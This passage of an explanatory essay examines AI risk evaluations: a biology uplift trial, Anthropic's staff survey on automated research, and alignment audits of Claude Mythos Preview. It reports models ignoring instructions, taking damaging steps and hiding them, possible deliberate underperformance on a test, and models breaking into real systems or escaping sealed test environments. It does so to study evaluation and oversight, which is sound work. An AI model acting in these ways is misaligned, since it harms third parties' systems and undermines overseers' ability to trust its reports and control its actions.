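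The trial was sound, but it was narrow in ways that matter for weapons risk. It used models from mid-2025, and GPT-5 became available only on day 28 of 39. The participants were novices with four hours' training in using AI. A trained biologist would know better what to ask and which answers to distrust. Participants also had at most 156 hours and could not study the tasks at home, whereas a determined group could keep trying for years. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

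Other features of the trial made success easier than it would be for an attacker. The researchers supplied an equipped laboratory and all the materials, simplified some tasks and never asked anyone to join the steps into one project. The 5.2% therefore does not mean that one novice in twenty could produce a dangerous virus with AI. These simplifications affected both groups, so they could have made AI's contribution look larger or smaller. For instance, if a model is especially good at helping people find suppliers or set up a laboratory, the trial would not have measured that help.

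The two studies from February 2026 are compatible because one measured correct answers and the other measured finished laboratory work, and a novice can get better answers without being able to use them. But the improvement of about 3.4 times in on-screen tests is larger than the upper limit of 2.62 times for a typical laboratory task. A developer that used exam scores to predict laboratory success would probably have overestimated how much these models helped novices in the laboratory.

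### Enough for caution, but not for reassurance

A developer needs evidence that a serious danger is plausible to justify a precaution with few drawbacks, but removing that precaution requires evidence that the danger is very unlikely when the people most likely to cause harm use the strongest models they can get. Anthropic's trial was small and its measurement scale was doubtful, but it did provide evidence that a serious danger from Opus 4 was plausible. It could not have justified keeping Opus 4 off the market, because that would have denied every user the model's benefits.

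Anthropic had some evidence of danger when it added the safeguards. Plan scores had more than doubled, and several outside testers said that Opus 4 behaved differently from any model they had tried. The safeguards were also narrow. If Anthropic had only imagined the danger, there would be a strong objection that its reasoning allows endless restrictions, since nobody can ever completely rule out a danger. But precautions tend to become permanent unless someone says in advance what would end them, so a developer that adds safeguards provisionally should specify what result would be good enough to remove them.

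Zhang and colleagues argue that developers and governments must either show that AI models don't make dangerous biology meaningfully easier, or put much stronger protections in place before making the models widely available. Their results support better blocking of dangerous information and more laboratory trials, but they are not enough to justify withholding models altogether, because all the tasks were done on a computer.

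The laboratory trial makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models give novices a very large average benefit, which weakens the case for expensive measures aimed at novices. Its upper limit of 2.62 can't be compared directly with the 2.8 that Anthropic considered acceptable, because the 2.62 refers to finishing laboratory tasks and the 2.8 to scores on written plans. The fact that the first number is slightly lower is therefore not a good reason to remove safeguards. The trial's result is also an average over three companies' models, and the Claude models produced only about a quarter of the text that participants used. A small average benefit could also hide a large one for a few skilled users, who matter most here. The researchers found no such differences on the cell-growing task, but there were too few successes on the harder tasks to look for them there.

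A more reassuring trial would include people with some training and give them current models with the best available tools. It would also run longer and have several times as many participants. Even then, the results would probably describe models that developers had already replaced. The laboratory trial ended three months after the release of Opus 4, and its results appeared six months after that. A developer could apply the results to a newer model only if other tests showed that the newer model was not much more capable.

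In September 2025, Anthropic wrote that it still applied its system for blocking information about biological weapons only to the Opus 4 family of models. Other developers took similar precautions that year, according to the second *International AI Safety Report*.

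## A survey of 16 staff: ruling out automated AI research with Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic could at least study the risk from biological weapons by comparing people who had Claude with people who didn't. It had no similar experiment for the risk that a model could automate the work of people who build AI. So it relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its employees when it released Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, in February 2026. METR later reviewed that evidence and agreed that the risk was very low, but it didn't think Anthropic had shown this.

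### The job of a junior researcher

A model reaches AI R&D-4, a capability threshold for AI research and development, if it can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic described this threshold as very high, because a model could do most of a junior researcher's short tasks and still be unable to manage a project lasting weeks.

Anthropic worries that such a model could speed up AI progress so much that the company's methods of assessing and reducing risk would no longer work. Its *Risk Report* (2026), also from February, adds that a country with a sudden lead in AI could gain enormous military power, and that models with harmful goals could use new technology to take control from humanity. Anthropic had no agreed estimate of how likely these outcomes were.

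A model that crosses the threshold needs ASL-3 security, which Opus 4.6 already had. Anthropic must also write a report on how it has reduced the risks from models that pursue goals of their own. It chose to write one for Opus 4.6 because it was unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold. A different survey result would therefore have changed little about the release. The survey mattered more to the Risk Report, in which Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research "very low".

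### Tests that could no longer rule out the danger

Anthropic had built a set of research tasks for this threshold. As with its rule-out tests in biology, a poor score would suggest that a model was not capable enough to be dangerous. Anthropic ran each task 30 times and reported the best score for most of them.

| Task | Threshold | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up low-level code | 100 times faster | 190 times faster |
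| Speed up the training of a small language model | 4 times faster | 34 times faster |
| Improve a weaker model's score on a text-based task | 0.9 | 0.975 |
| Forecast from past data, hard version | Error of 5.3 or less | Error of 5.86 |
| Write a compiler for an unfamiliar language | 90% of complex tests | 65.8% |
| Do small versions of Anthropic's own research projects | 0.6 | 0.61 |

Anthropic said that Opus 4.6 had *saturated* most of these tests and that it would probably stop using them. A test is usually called saturated when models score too close to the maximum to be told apart. The small research projects, however, had stopped being useful because models now scored above 0.6, the cautious limit below which Anthropic could be confident that a model was not a junior researcher. The previous model had already scored 0.604, and a score of 0.61 meant only that Anthropic had to look more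 closely.

Opus 4.6 still fell short on the forecasting task and the compiler, which is some evidence that it could not do the whole job. It solved an average of 21.24 out of 45 hard problems from SWE-bench Verified, just below Anthropic's mark of 22.5 for a lower threshold. That small gap means little because OpenAI found that some of the benchmark's hidden tests reject correct answers.

One result made Anthropic less confident. With an experimental scaffold (the software around a model that gives it tools and organises its work), Opus 4.6 made the low-level code 427 times faster, more than double its best speedup with the standard scaffold. Anthropic took this as a sign that its usual tools did not bring out all of the model's ability.

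### Eleven, three and two

Anthropic asked 16 members of its technical staff whether better scaffolding and tools could turn Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users of Claude, whose work may be unusually easy to automate, so Anthropic also included people from general research and maintenance. It acknowledged that people who have used a model less may not know what it can do.

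Eleven people answered that this was unlikely. Three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already replace a junior researcher. Anthropic then contacted those five, several of whom had given other answers that seemed inconsistent, such as that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. According to Anthropic, all five either had been thinking of a different or easier standard or became more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

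That was not quite accurate. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that one of the five never directly answered the question, even after Anthropic got in touch. In a summary of its original review, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for counting this missing answer as a negative one. METR dropped the criticism from the updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the claim. In fact, 15 people put the chance below 50%, some only after a second conversation, and one gave no direct answer.

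The follow-up could also lower the number of answers that implied more risk but not raise it, because Anthropic questioned only the people who gave those answers. Some of the other eleven may have applied too strict a standard, but nobody asked them. METR rated this a minor problem because it found no sign in the summaries it saw that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. Anthropic had good reason to query inconsistent answers, but it should have asked all 16 people the same follow-up questions.

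### Sixteen answers of "under 50%"

The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 45% had to tick the same box as one who put it at 0.1%. As METR pointed out, the answers were compatible with any probability from 0% to 50%.

Unanimous answers would not have narrowed that range. If all 16 people had privately put the chance at 40%, they would all have ticked "unlikely". Multiplying their probabilities together would be a mistake, because everyone was judging the same model and their answers are not 16 separate pieces of evidence.

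A larger survey would not have solved this problem either. If Anthropic had picked the 16 people at random and none had chosen a higher answer, the share of all technical staff who would choose one could still be as high as 17%, by an exact version of the rule of three. With 1,000 people, the limit would fall to 0.3%. But these figures describe how many employees would choose a higher answer, not the probability that the model could do the job.

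How much the missing detail matters depends on what would follow if a model did cross the threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that a model able to replace junior researchers has a 2% chance of leading to a catastrophe. If there is a 45% chance that Opus 4.6 is such a model, the overall risk is 0.45 × 2%, or 0.9%. If the chance is 1%, the risk is 0.02%. A developer that accepts at most a 0.1% risk should hold the model back in the first case and could release it in the second. Anthropic collected no survey answers that could distinguish the two cases, and it had no agreed figure to use in place of the invented 2%.

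METR recommended adding an option such as "very unlikely", defined as below 1%, or letting people write any percentage. Employees might not be able to tell a 1% chance from a 3% chance, but most could probably tell either from 45%.

### METR's other objections

Anthropic shared the survey questions and some other unpublished evidence with METR. METR rated its objections by importance. A "significant" issue creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim but doesn't overturn the report's main conclusion.

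| Objection | METR's rating |
|---|---|
| The lowest answer covered everything from 0% to 50% | Significant |
| Staff may misjudge how AI affects their work | Significant |
| AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it | Significant |
| Anthropic gave no argument that AI research would be automated before other dangerous research | Significant |
| The survey's title and wording may have influenced the answers | Minor |
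| Anthropic followed up only the answers that implied more risk | Minor |
| Only 16 people answered | Minor |

METR was right to treat the small sample, the survey's most obvious weakness, as a minor one, because asking more people the same question would not have fixed the significant problems.

The survey was called "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" and opened by telling staff that Anthropic would use it to help rule ASL-4, the next safety level, out or in. The label above the crucial question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this could have nudged people towards answers that made the model look less capable. Anthropic could have tested for this by giving half the staff a neutral version, although comparing two groups of eight would reveal only a very large effect.

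METR's point about speed is more serious because it concerns construct validity. Anthropic asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace a researcher, but one of the dangers it described was a rapid acceleration of research, which doesn't require replacing anyone. METR gives the example of AI systems that do all the engineering, run every experiment and analyse the results while people choose the direction. Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which people spend 10 choosing what to do and 90 doing it. If AI cuts the 90 days to 9, the project takes 19 days, and research moves more than five times as fast.

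The weaknesses staff noticed in Opus 4.6 don't rule this out. They said it lacked taste in finding simple solutions and didn't understand the organisation's priorities, which are mostly weaknesses in choosing what to do. Some also said it had finished week-long tasks in less than a day with some human help. But they reported weaknesses in execution too, such as losing track of large codebases and struggling to revise a plan, so there is no reason to think Opus 4.6 had reached the stage METR described.

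### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the argument

METR agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. But it wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in Anthropic's report. Its agreement depended on its own tests of the model and on months of use without any credible report of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research. Some of the unpublished evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes, also pointed towards a lower risk, but METR did not consider it sufficient.

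METR's agreement therefore doesn't show that Anthropic had enough evidence in February, before the months of public use. The lack of reports is also better evidence against complete automation than against a large speedup inside an AI company, which outsiders might not notice. METR's conclusion did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, the more capable model that followed.

Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, though METR hopes to replace this arrangement with one that allows only redactions. Anthropic made no redactions. The veto is a reason to trust the published verdict a little less, but the review was critical enough to suggest that the veto had little effect.

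### Developers who misjudged their own speed

METR doubted the survey partly because of a randomised trial it ran in 2025 with 16 experienced software developers. They listed 246 tasks on open-source projects they already worked on, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%).

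A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI therefore took about 119 with it, while the developers believed it had taken 80. Even though they had done the work themselves, they mistook a slowdown for a speedup.

The implication for Anthropic's survey is less clear. Anthropic's employees estimated that Opus 4.6 had raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%. The developers in METR's trial overestimated how much AI helped them, which is a good reason to suspect that these figures were also too high. If they were, the model was less capable than the employees thought, and ruling out the threshold was safer than it looked.

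But for the main survey question, staff had to guess what Opus 4.6 could do after three months of work on better tools, and they could easily have guessed too low. Someone who had used only the standard scaffold would have had little reason to expect that another scaffold could more than double the model's best result on a task. METR was especially sceptical of people's ability to judge the upper limit of a model they had not used much. Its trial shows that confident, experienced people can be badly wrong about AI and their work, though not in which direction Anthropic's staff might have been wrong. Averaging the answers would not remove an error that most respondents shared, just as it would not remove the effect of patients' hopes in the MDMA trials.

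### Developers who would not work without AI

METR started a new trial in August 2025 with newer AI tools. It covered 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). The returning developers were 18% faster with AI (95% interval from 38% faster to 9% slower), and the new recruits were 4% faster (15% faster to 9% slower). Both intervals include zero change.

METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low, because many of the developers who expected the most from AI declined to take part. They didn't want to do half of their work without it, even for $50 an hour. METR had paid $150 an hour in the first trial, and the lower rate probably also put people off. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks METR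 had assigned to be done without it.

This can distort a result substantially. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks of equal length, and AI cuts the time by 5% on 60 of them and by 50% on the other 40. The average saving is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 50% = 23%. If the developer withholds 30 of the 40 tasks on which AI helps most, the trial covers 60 tasks with a saving of 5% and 10 with a saving of 50%, so the average saving is about 11%, less than half the true figure. Random assignment would give a sound estimate for the 70 tasks in the trial, but not for all 100.

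The data had other problems. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. Others produced work of different quality with AI, or took on different kinds of task. METR thinks developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but says its data are only very weak evidence of how much faster.

METR is considering shorter and more intensive trials, perhaps with higher pay, and trials in which it sets the tasks itself. It could also assign developers, instead of individual tasks, to the AI or no-AI condition. Developers would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part.

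Anthropic would face the same difficulty if it tried to replace its survey with a trial. Researchers who use Claude for most of their work would have to stop using it long enough to provide a comparison. Those who would lose the most by stopping would be the most reluctant, and their work is also the clearest evidence of how far automation has gone.

### What staff can see that tests can't

The best argument for asking employees is that they see the model doing the job in question. Anthropic argued that measuring effects on its own research could be more efficient and ultimately more accurate than building another fixed set of tasks. A junior researcher must handle unclear instructions, notice when a change will break something no test covers, and drop a plan when new information arrives. Staff reported that Opus 4.6 had trouble with all of these. Most of Anthropic's automated tests covered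 shorter tasks with clear scores, so they could not reliably reveal such problems. Testers of GPT-4o similarly noticed a change in tone that OpenAI's tests had missed.

Specific failures are especially useful here because the threshold requires full automation, so a model that can't do one essential part of the job doesn't meet it. Anthropic also looked at how staff used Claude for programming and found a significant number of real research tasks that Opus 4.6 failed and that a junior researcher would have found straightforward. Those failures would be hard to dismiss as a matter of opinion, and outsiders could check them if Anthropic published examples.

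Employees have much weaker grounds for predicting whether better tools would fix these failures. Anthropic could have separated the two kinds of judgement by asking staff to document tasks the model had failed, then giving engineers a few weeks to build a scaffold that could complete them. If the engineers succeeded quickly, the staff's predictions would deserve less trust. The survey question had a three-month deadline, so Anthropic could also have recorded each person's percentage and checked later who had been right.

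Anthropic was more cautious in the system card than its headline result suggests. It called this conclusion more tenuous than for any earlier model, described its position as a "gray zone", and expected that near-future models could well cross the threshold. The evidence justified that caution, but a survey of 16 employees was not enough to support the claim that the risk was "very low".

### New evidence and a new threshold

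Anthropic's later reports in 2026 used a wider range of evidence. *When AI builds itself* (2026), published in June, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. This is a record of real work and doesn't depend on anyone's memory. But it is a poor measure of automated research, because Claude could write every line while people still made every important decision.

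According to a summary by tokenfeed, 130 employees in a larger Anthropic survey estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive, and the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. METR's first trial suggests that the company was right to lower the estimate.

In August, Anthropic published its second Risk Report. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that the company considered its research significantly faster than it would be without AI, but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic's policy now treats a doubling of the pace of AI progress, caused by automated research, as an early warning. This warning sign covers the danger METR had raised, that AI could speed up research without fully automating it.

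In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) describes CoBench, a new test of how often a model can find the underlying cause of problems that Anthropic's staff had run into and solved. Anthropic left out the problems that Claude Mythos Preview could already solve reliably. It estimated that a model able to substitute for its research staff would score about 85%.

| Model | CoBench score |
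|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 54.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 50.3% |
| "Model 2", for internal use only | 62.8% |

CoBench is closer to the target setting than most of the February tests because its problems come from Anthropic's own work, and scores can still rise before reaching the 85% mark. But it is still narrow, since finding the cause of a known problem is only part of a researcher's job. The 85% mark is also a matter of judgement. Leaving out the problems that Mythos Preview solved reliably lowers that model's score in particular, so the other models may look better by comparison than they should.

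Anthropic also tracked a combined measure of its models' abilities over time. Its Opus models were on the existing trend line. The Mythos models were several months ahead of it, but Anthropic did not attribute the jump to AI doing the research. A trend line can show that progress has accelerated, but not why. It could also stay straight while AI helped a great deal, if research was becoming harder at the same time. thezvi raises that possibility but finds it a stretch.

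The February and August assessments are difficult to compare because both the standard and the evidence changed. In August, Anthropic argued that its models could not substitute for its entire research staff, which is much harder than replacing one junior employee. thezvi reports that by then substantial numbers of engineers were saying a model might fully replace junior employees within several months. In February, such answers would have counted towards crossing the threshold. The rating for automated research was "very low" in February. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) gives the August rating as "low", with noticeably less conviction than before, partly because Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated.

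## Clean safety tests and rare or hidden misbehaviour: Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's staff survey concerned what Claude Opus 4.6 could do. Developers also need to know what a model will do when people give it real work and supervise it only lightly. To find out, testers put the model in situations where it could misbehave and record whether it does. A clean result may mean the model is safe, but a faulty model can also pass if it misbehaves very rarely or can tell that someone is testing it. In April 2026, Anthropic had to allow for both possibilities when it assessed Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model available to only a small group of outside customers.

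### What a clean result is worth

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how far a clean result should change somebody's mind. (A red team is a group of testers who try to provoke harmful behaviour.) In her main example, either the model gives harmful answers at an elevated rate, p, or it gives them at an acceptable rate, half as high. The *likelihood ratio* of a clean result is the probability of getting that result if the rate is elevated, divided by the probability of getting it if the rate is acceptable. A model with rate p has a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ of answering n prompts without a single harmful answer, so the ratio is

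[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ.

Multiplying the odds of elevated risk before the test by this ratio gives the odds afterwards. A ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged, and a ratio of 0.1 cuts them tenfold. To cut the odds to a fraction t of what they were, testers need a ratio of t or less. Taking logarithms gives the number of prompts:

n ≥ ln t / ln[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)].

When p is small, this is roughly 2 × ln(1/t)/p, so a harm ten times rarer takes about ten times as many prompts.

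| Effect of a clean result on the odds of elevated risk | Prompts needed if p = 1% | If p = 0.1% | If p = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves them | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Cuts them tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Cuts them a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, has 520 prompts. If the elevated rate is 1%, clean answers to all of them cut the odds of elevated risk more than tenfold. At 0.1%, they multiply the odds by only 0.77, which would lower a 50% probability of elevated risk to 44%.

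Part of the difficulty is that Kaur compares two fairly similar models. If the acceptable model never gave a harmful answer, 69 clean answers, instead of 138, would halve the odds that the tested model is one that gives harmful answers 1% of the time. But for a harmful-answer rate of 0.1%, 520 clean answers would only multiply the odds by 0.59, because a model with that rate has a 59% chance of passing all 520 prompts. By the rule of three, 520 clean answers rule out rates above about 0.6%, which may be useful for common harms but is weak evidence about rare ones.

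The size of the change testers need depends on the decision threshold and on how likely elevated risk seemed before testing. Kaur gives the example of a regulator who thinks releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying unnecessarily. Starting from even odds, the regulator needs a ratio of 0.01, which takes 9,204 clean prompts at a rate of 0.1%. Starting from a 5% probability of elevated risk, a ratio of 0.19 would be low enough, which takes about 3,300 prompts.

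These figures hold only if the trials are independent, which they rarely are. Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one of them will probably refuse the others. Suppose there are 25 prompts per template and the correlation between answers to prompts from the same template is 0.1. The standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, so 520 prompts give about as much information as 153 independent ones.

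The test prompts also have to resemble the prompts the model will receive in use. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries and found the benchmark prompts were over three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Those queries came from ordinary conversations, so the comparison doesn't show how well the benchmarks represent deliberate attacks. Clean answers on one kind of prompt, however many, don't set a limit on the harm rate for another kind unless there is a separate reason to think the two rates are linked.

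### Better tests and longer tests

A test that separates dangerous models from acceptable ones more sharply can provide much stronger evidence than a longer one. Suppose a team of experts could provoke harmful behaviour in 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails with a given model, the likelihood ratio of dangerous to acceptable is 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. A fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 clean answers to match that at a rate of 0.1%.

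Suppose a second team succeeds just as often with dangerous models but also succeeds with 85% of acceptable ones. Its failure gives a ratio of 0.1/0.15, or 0.67. Even five independent failures would lower the ratio only to 0.13, which is weaker evidence than one failure by the first team. A developer that reports only how often its testers succeed with dangerous models can't show which kind of team it has. Kaur invented these rates as an illustration. She also warns against counting each question an expert asks as a separate trial. If every question depends on the previous answer, the whole attempt is one trial.

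To estimate a test's *detection rate*, the share of faulty models it catches, testers need a positive control, a model they already know has the fault. Kaur writes that developers routinely build such models but hardly ever report how often their tests catch them. Without that figure, she argues, nobody can tell how strong the evidence from a clean result is.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows why. Call a model *misaligned* if it pursues goals, or uses methods, that its developer did not intend. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a new model is seriously misaligned, and that the tests never raise a false alarm. If the tests catch a share d of misaligned models, the probability that a model with a clean result is misaligned is

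0.05 × (1 − d) / [0.05 × (1 − d) + 0.95].

| Detection rate | Chance of misalignment after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 50% | 2.6% |
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 0.05% |

With a decision threshold of 1%, a clean result would justify release if the test had a detection rate of 90% but not if it had one of 50%, even if the test reports looked identical.

### What Anthropic tested and concluded

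Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assesses whether Mythos Preview might act on its own in ways that make a later disaster more likely. Anthropic was mostly worried about its own heavy use of the model, because a misaligned model could do poor work on safety research, leave hidden weaknesses in code, tamper with the data used to train its successors, or run where nobody was monitoring it.

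Anthropic drew on several kinds of evidence. It looked for training tasks that rewarded bad behaviour and monitored what the model did during training. It ran an alignment audit, in which people and other AI models staged situations to bring out hidden goals or deception. It also tested whether the model could keep secrets and examined how the model behaved when Anthropic's employees used it for their work.

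On almost every measure, Mythos Preview was the best-aligned model Anthropic had released. Anthropic still thought it probably posed the greatest alignment risk of them all, because people gave it harder work with less supervision. Anthropic compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients to more dangerous places.

Mythos Preview's main fault was recklessness. When it met an obstacle, it occasionally ignored instructions or took damaging steps to finish the task. In fewer than 0.0002% of its outputs, it was also dishonest about such actions or tried to make them harder to notice. All the severe incidents involved earlier versions of the model.

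A rate of 0.0002% is 1 in 500,000. A benchmark of 520 prompts would have about a 0.1% chance of revealing behaviour that rare, and testers would need about 1.5 million prompts for a 95% chance. Anthropic could find the behaviour because it was monitoring real use on a large scale. Even in the early stages, employees found the most concerning behaviour while using the model in complex settings, not in the planned tests. The true rate of dishonesty may be higher than 0.0002%, since that figure includes only what the monitoring system detected.

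Anthropic concluded with "moderate confidence" that Mythos Preview had no unknown tendencies that would increase risk. It rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". That rating also depended on how likely Anthropic's monitoring and security were to catch or stop a harmful attempt.

Anthropic was confident partly because earlier models had shown no signs of consistent harmful goals after release, so its training methods probably didn't tend to produce them. It gave this argument less weight than before because Mythos Preview was a bigger advance than previous releases. thezvi dislikes such arguments in general, and this one especially. The earlier models' record provides some evidence about the starting probability, the 5% in the example above, but the evidence gets weaker as the new model differs more from the old ones.

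thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, also objects that a model this capable was bound to look aligned, because it had both the incentive and the ability to do so. In terms of Bayes' rule, his claim is that a misaligned Mythos would have passed anyway, so that passing tells us almost nothing. Anthropic's best answer is that the model was bad at keeping secrets. When testers told it to carry out a hidden task while reasoning at length, it succeeded without detection only about 3.8% of the time. It also failed to protect a secret password reliably over long conversations.

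This answer is partly convincing, but the trend is worrying because earlier models had almost never succeeded at the hidden tasks. Anthropic also could not rule out that Mythos Preview had deliberately done badly. In one test of research ability, the model chose a worse-scoring solution to look less suspicious. A technical error also let the scoring software see the model's written reasoning in about 8% of training episodes. A model that gets better scores when its reasoning looks good may learn to leave things out of that reasoning. Anthropic did not know whether this had happened.

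### How many misaligned models the audit would catch

As positive controls, Anthropic's researchers trained models to be misaligned in four exercises and checked whether the auditing methods would expose them. The audits succeeded in the first three exercises and failed in the latest one.

The model in the latest exercise put faults into code, but only after extended use under particular conditions, which the audit never created. Anthropic pointed out that its employees' current use of its models didn't create them either, and that its separate monitoring system detected the bad behaviour. Both facts reduce the danger from a model like this one, but they don't make the audit's clean result more informative. A new tool or way of working could also create the conditions later.

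Three successes in four attempts would suggest a detection rate of 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 19% to 99%. If the chance of misalignment was 5% before testing, a clean result would lower it to somewhere between 0.03% and 4.1%. Even this wide range is valid only if the four exercises are a fair sample of the ways a model could be misaligned, and they are not. The earlier exercises used less capable models, and researchers had worked hard to hide the fault in only one of them. An automated auditor working alone found only 7 of 10 odd behaviours that researchers had planted in an older model.

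The exercises provide a little evidence about false alarms. In one, the auditors identified all three saboteur models and cleared both harmless ones. In another, the automated audit rated four misaligned models as worse than the ordinary models they were based on, but a brief manual review found some concerning behaviour in the ordinary models too.

A single detection rate can also hide an important difference between kinds of misalignment. Anthropic distinguishes a model that has the same harmful goals in most situations from one that misbehaves only in certain circumstances. Audits are better at finding the first kind, because there are more opportunities to notice it. Suppose each kind has a 2.5% chance of being present, and that the audit catches 90% of the first and 10% of the second. After a clean result, the total risk is

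(0.25% + 2.25%) / (0.25% + 2.25% + 95%) = 2.6%,

and nine tenths of it comes from misbehaviour that appears only in certain circumstances. Making the audit perfect at finding consistent harmful goals would lower the total only to 2.3%. Anthropic accordingly relied more on employees' use and on monitoring to find misbehaviour of the rarer sort. It considered this second kind less dangerous, since the circumstances that trigger it may not coincide with a good opportunity to do harm.

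### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness lowers the detection rate. A staged scenario may contain clues that real work doesn't, such as an invented company with no history or an unusually convenient chance to break a rule. A model may behave better when these clues appear simply because it has learned to respond differently to things that look like exams, which doesn't require an elaborate plan.

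Suppose there is a 40% chance that a misaligned model would recognise the whole evaluation suite as a test and behave well throughout. Even an unlimited number of such tests would catch at most 60% of misaligned models, and clean results could not reduce a 5% risk of misalignment below 2.1%. Kaur makes the same point about independence. If every answer follows from one decision to behave well, a thousand clean answers may contain little more information than one. A positive control can also mislead if it is worse at recognising tests than the model under assessment.

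Because Mythos Preview might recognise when it was being tested, Anthropic relied mainly on evidence from its employees' use of the model. The model was doing real work, so there was no test for it to recognise. This evidence is limited because ordinary work contains few of the strange or extreme situations in which a hidden fault might appear.

Anthropic suppressed the patterns inside Mythos Preview that are associated with recognising a test, then repeated some of its tests. The model became modestly more willing to follow harmful instructions and help with misuse, but its levels of deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. This is some evidence that the clean results on those last three behaviours didn't depend only on the model recognising the tests. But Anthropic had no direct proof that the method would expose a model that was hiding its misalignment, and it hadn't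 used the method in its most realistic tests.

The UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, built a tool that imitates how AI companies use models internally, to make its tests more realistic. When it ran real tasks through the tool, models couldn't reliably tell them from records of actual use. The models could still recognise the safety scenarios to some extent, which suggests that the temptation written into a scenario can reveal that it is a test even when the setting looks real. The institute found no sabotage of research in three earlier Claude models.

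Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rated 19 studies of properties that could help an AI system escape human control, such as deception and self-preservation, and found that none had high external validity. This affects alarming results as well as reassuring ones, since an artificial scenario may provoke deception that would never happen in ordinary use. The studies covered systems available up to mid-2025, so they don't show how newer models behave. Uuk and colleagues add that, for the most dangerous properties, researchers may be unable to achieve high external validity responsibly. For example, a completely realistic test of whether a model will attack computers would put real computers at risk.

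### Real systems that looked like part of the test

Something like this happened by accident. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month later, explains that an outside evaluator had misconfigured the test environment and left it connected to the internet. The models were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards so that testers could measure their full ability.

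Anthropic had started looking for such incidents after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the OpenAI agents eventually got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5, a later model than Mythos Preview, had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's own tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

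In the incidents disclosed on 30 July, testers had told the models that the environment was simulated and had no internet access. In one case, the fictional target also shared its name with a real website. Anthropic's early view was that the models may have explained away signs that the systems were real, and that they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. It had not yet established how far the models knew they were on the real internet.

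These models may have behaved worse because they thought they were in a test, whereas the usual worry about evaluation awareness is that models behave better when they think they are being tested. Testers can't solve this just by making tests harder to recognise, since a model that treats real systems as simulated may damage them.

Anthropic had described both faults in earlier system cards, so its tests had not missed them altogether. But a developer can know that a model is sometimes reckless without knowing what it will do when the instructions misdescribe its surroundings and the usual safeguards are off. Anthropic also admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but for most it had only reviewed a sample of the records afterwards.

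The company paused its external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and resumed them under new rules. Evaluators should now check before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, and monitor it continuously. They should also tell the model what it must not do, rather than what is supposedly impossible. If somebody has left a connection open, a statement that there is no internet is false, but an instruction not to use the internet still applies.

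As a positive control, Anthropic then trained a model on 80 tasks that rewarded cheating and put it in simulations based partly on that summer's incidents. The model broke out of its simulated environment and attacked simulated outside systems. None of the several publicly available Anthropic models put through the same simulations misbehaved to the same degree. The simulations can therefore detect severe misalignment of this type. They are less reassuring about milder recklessness, because Claude models had just broken into real systems.

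The incidents weaken the case for relying on a clean test result in conditions nobody has tested, even when the developer already knows the model's main faults. They don't refute the rating Anthropic gave Mythos Preview in April, which concerned the risk of a much larger disaster starting inside the company.

### A failed test can be enough: GPT-6.1 Astra

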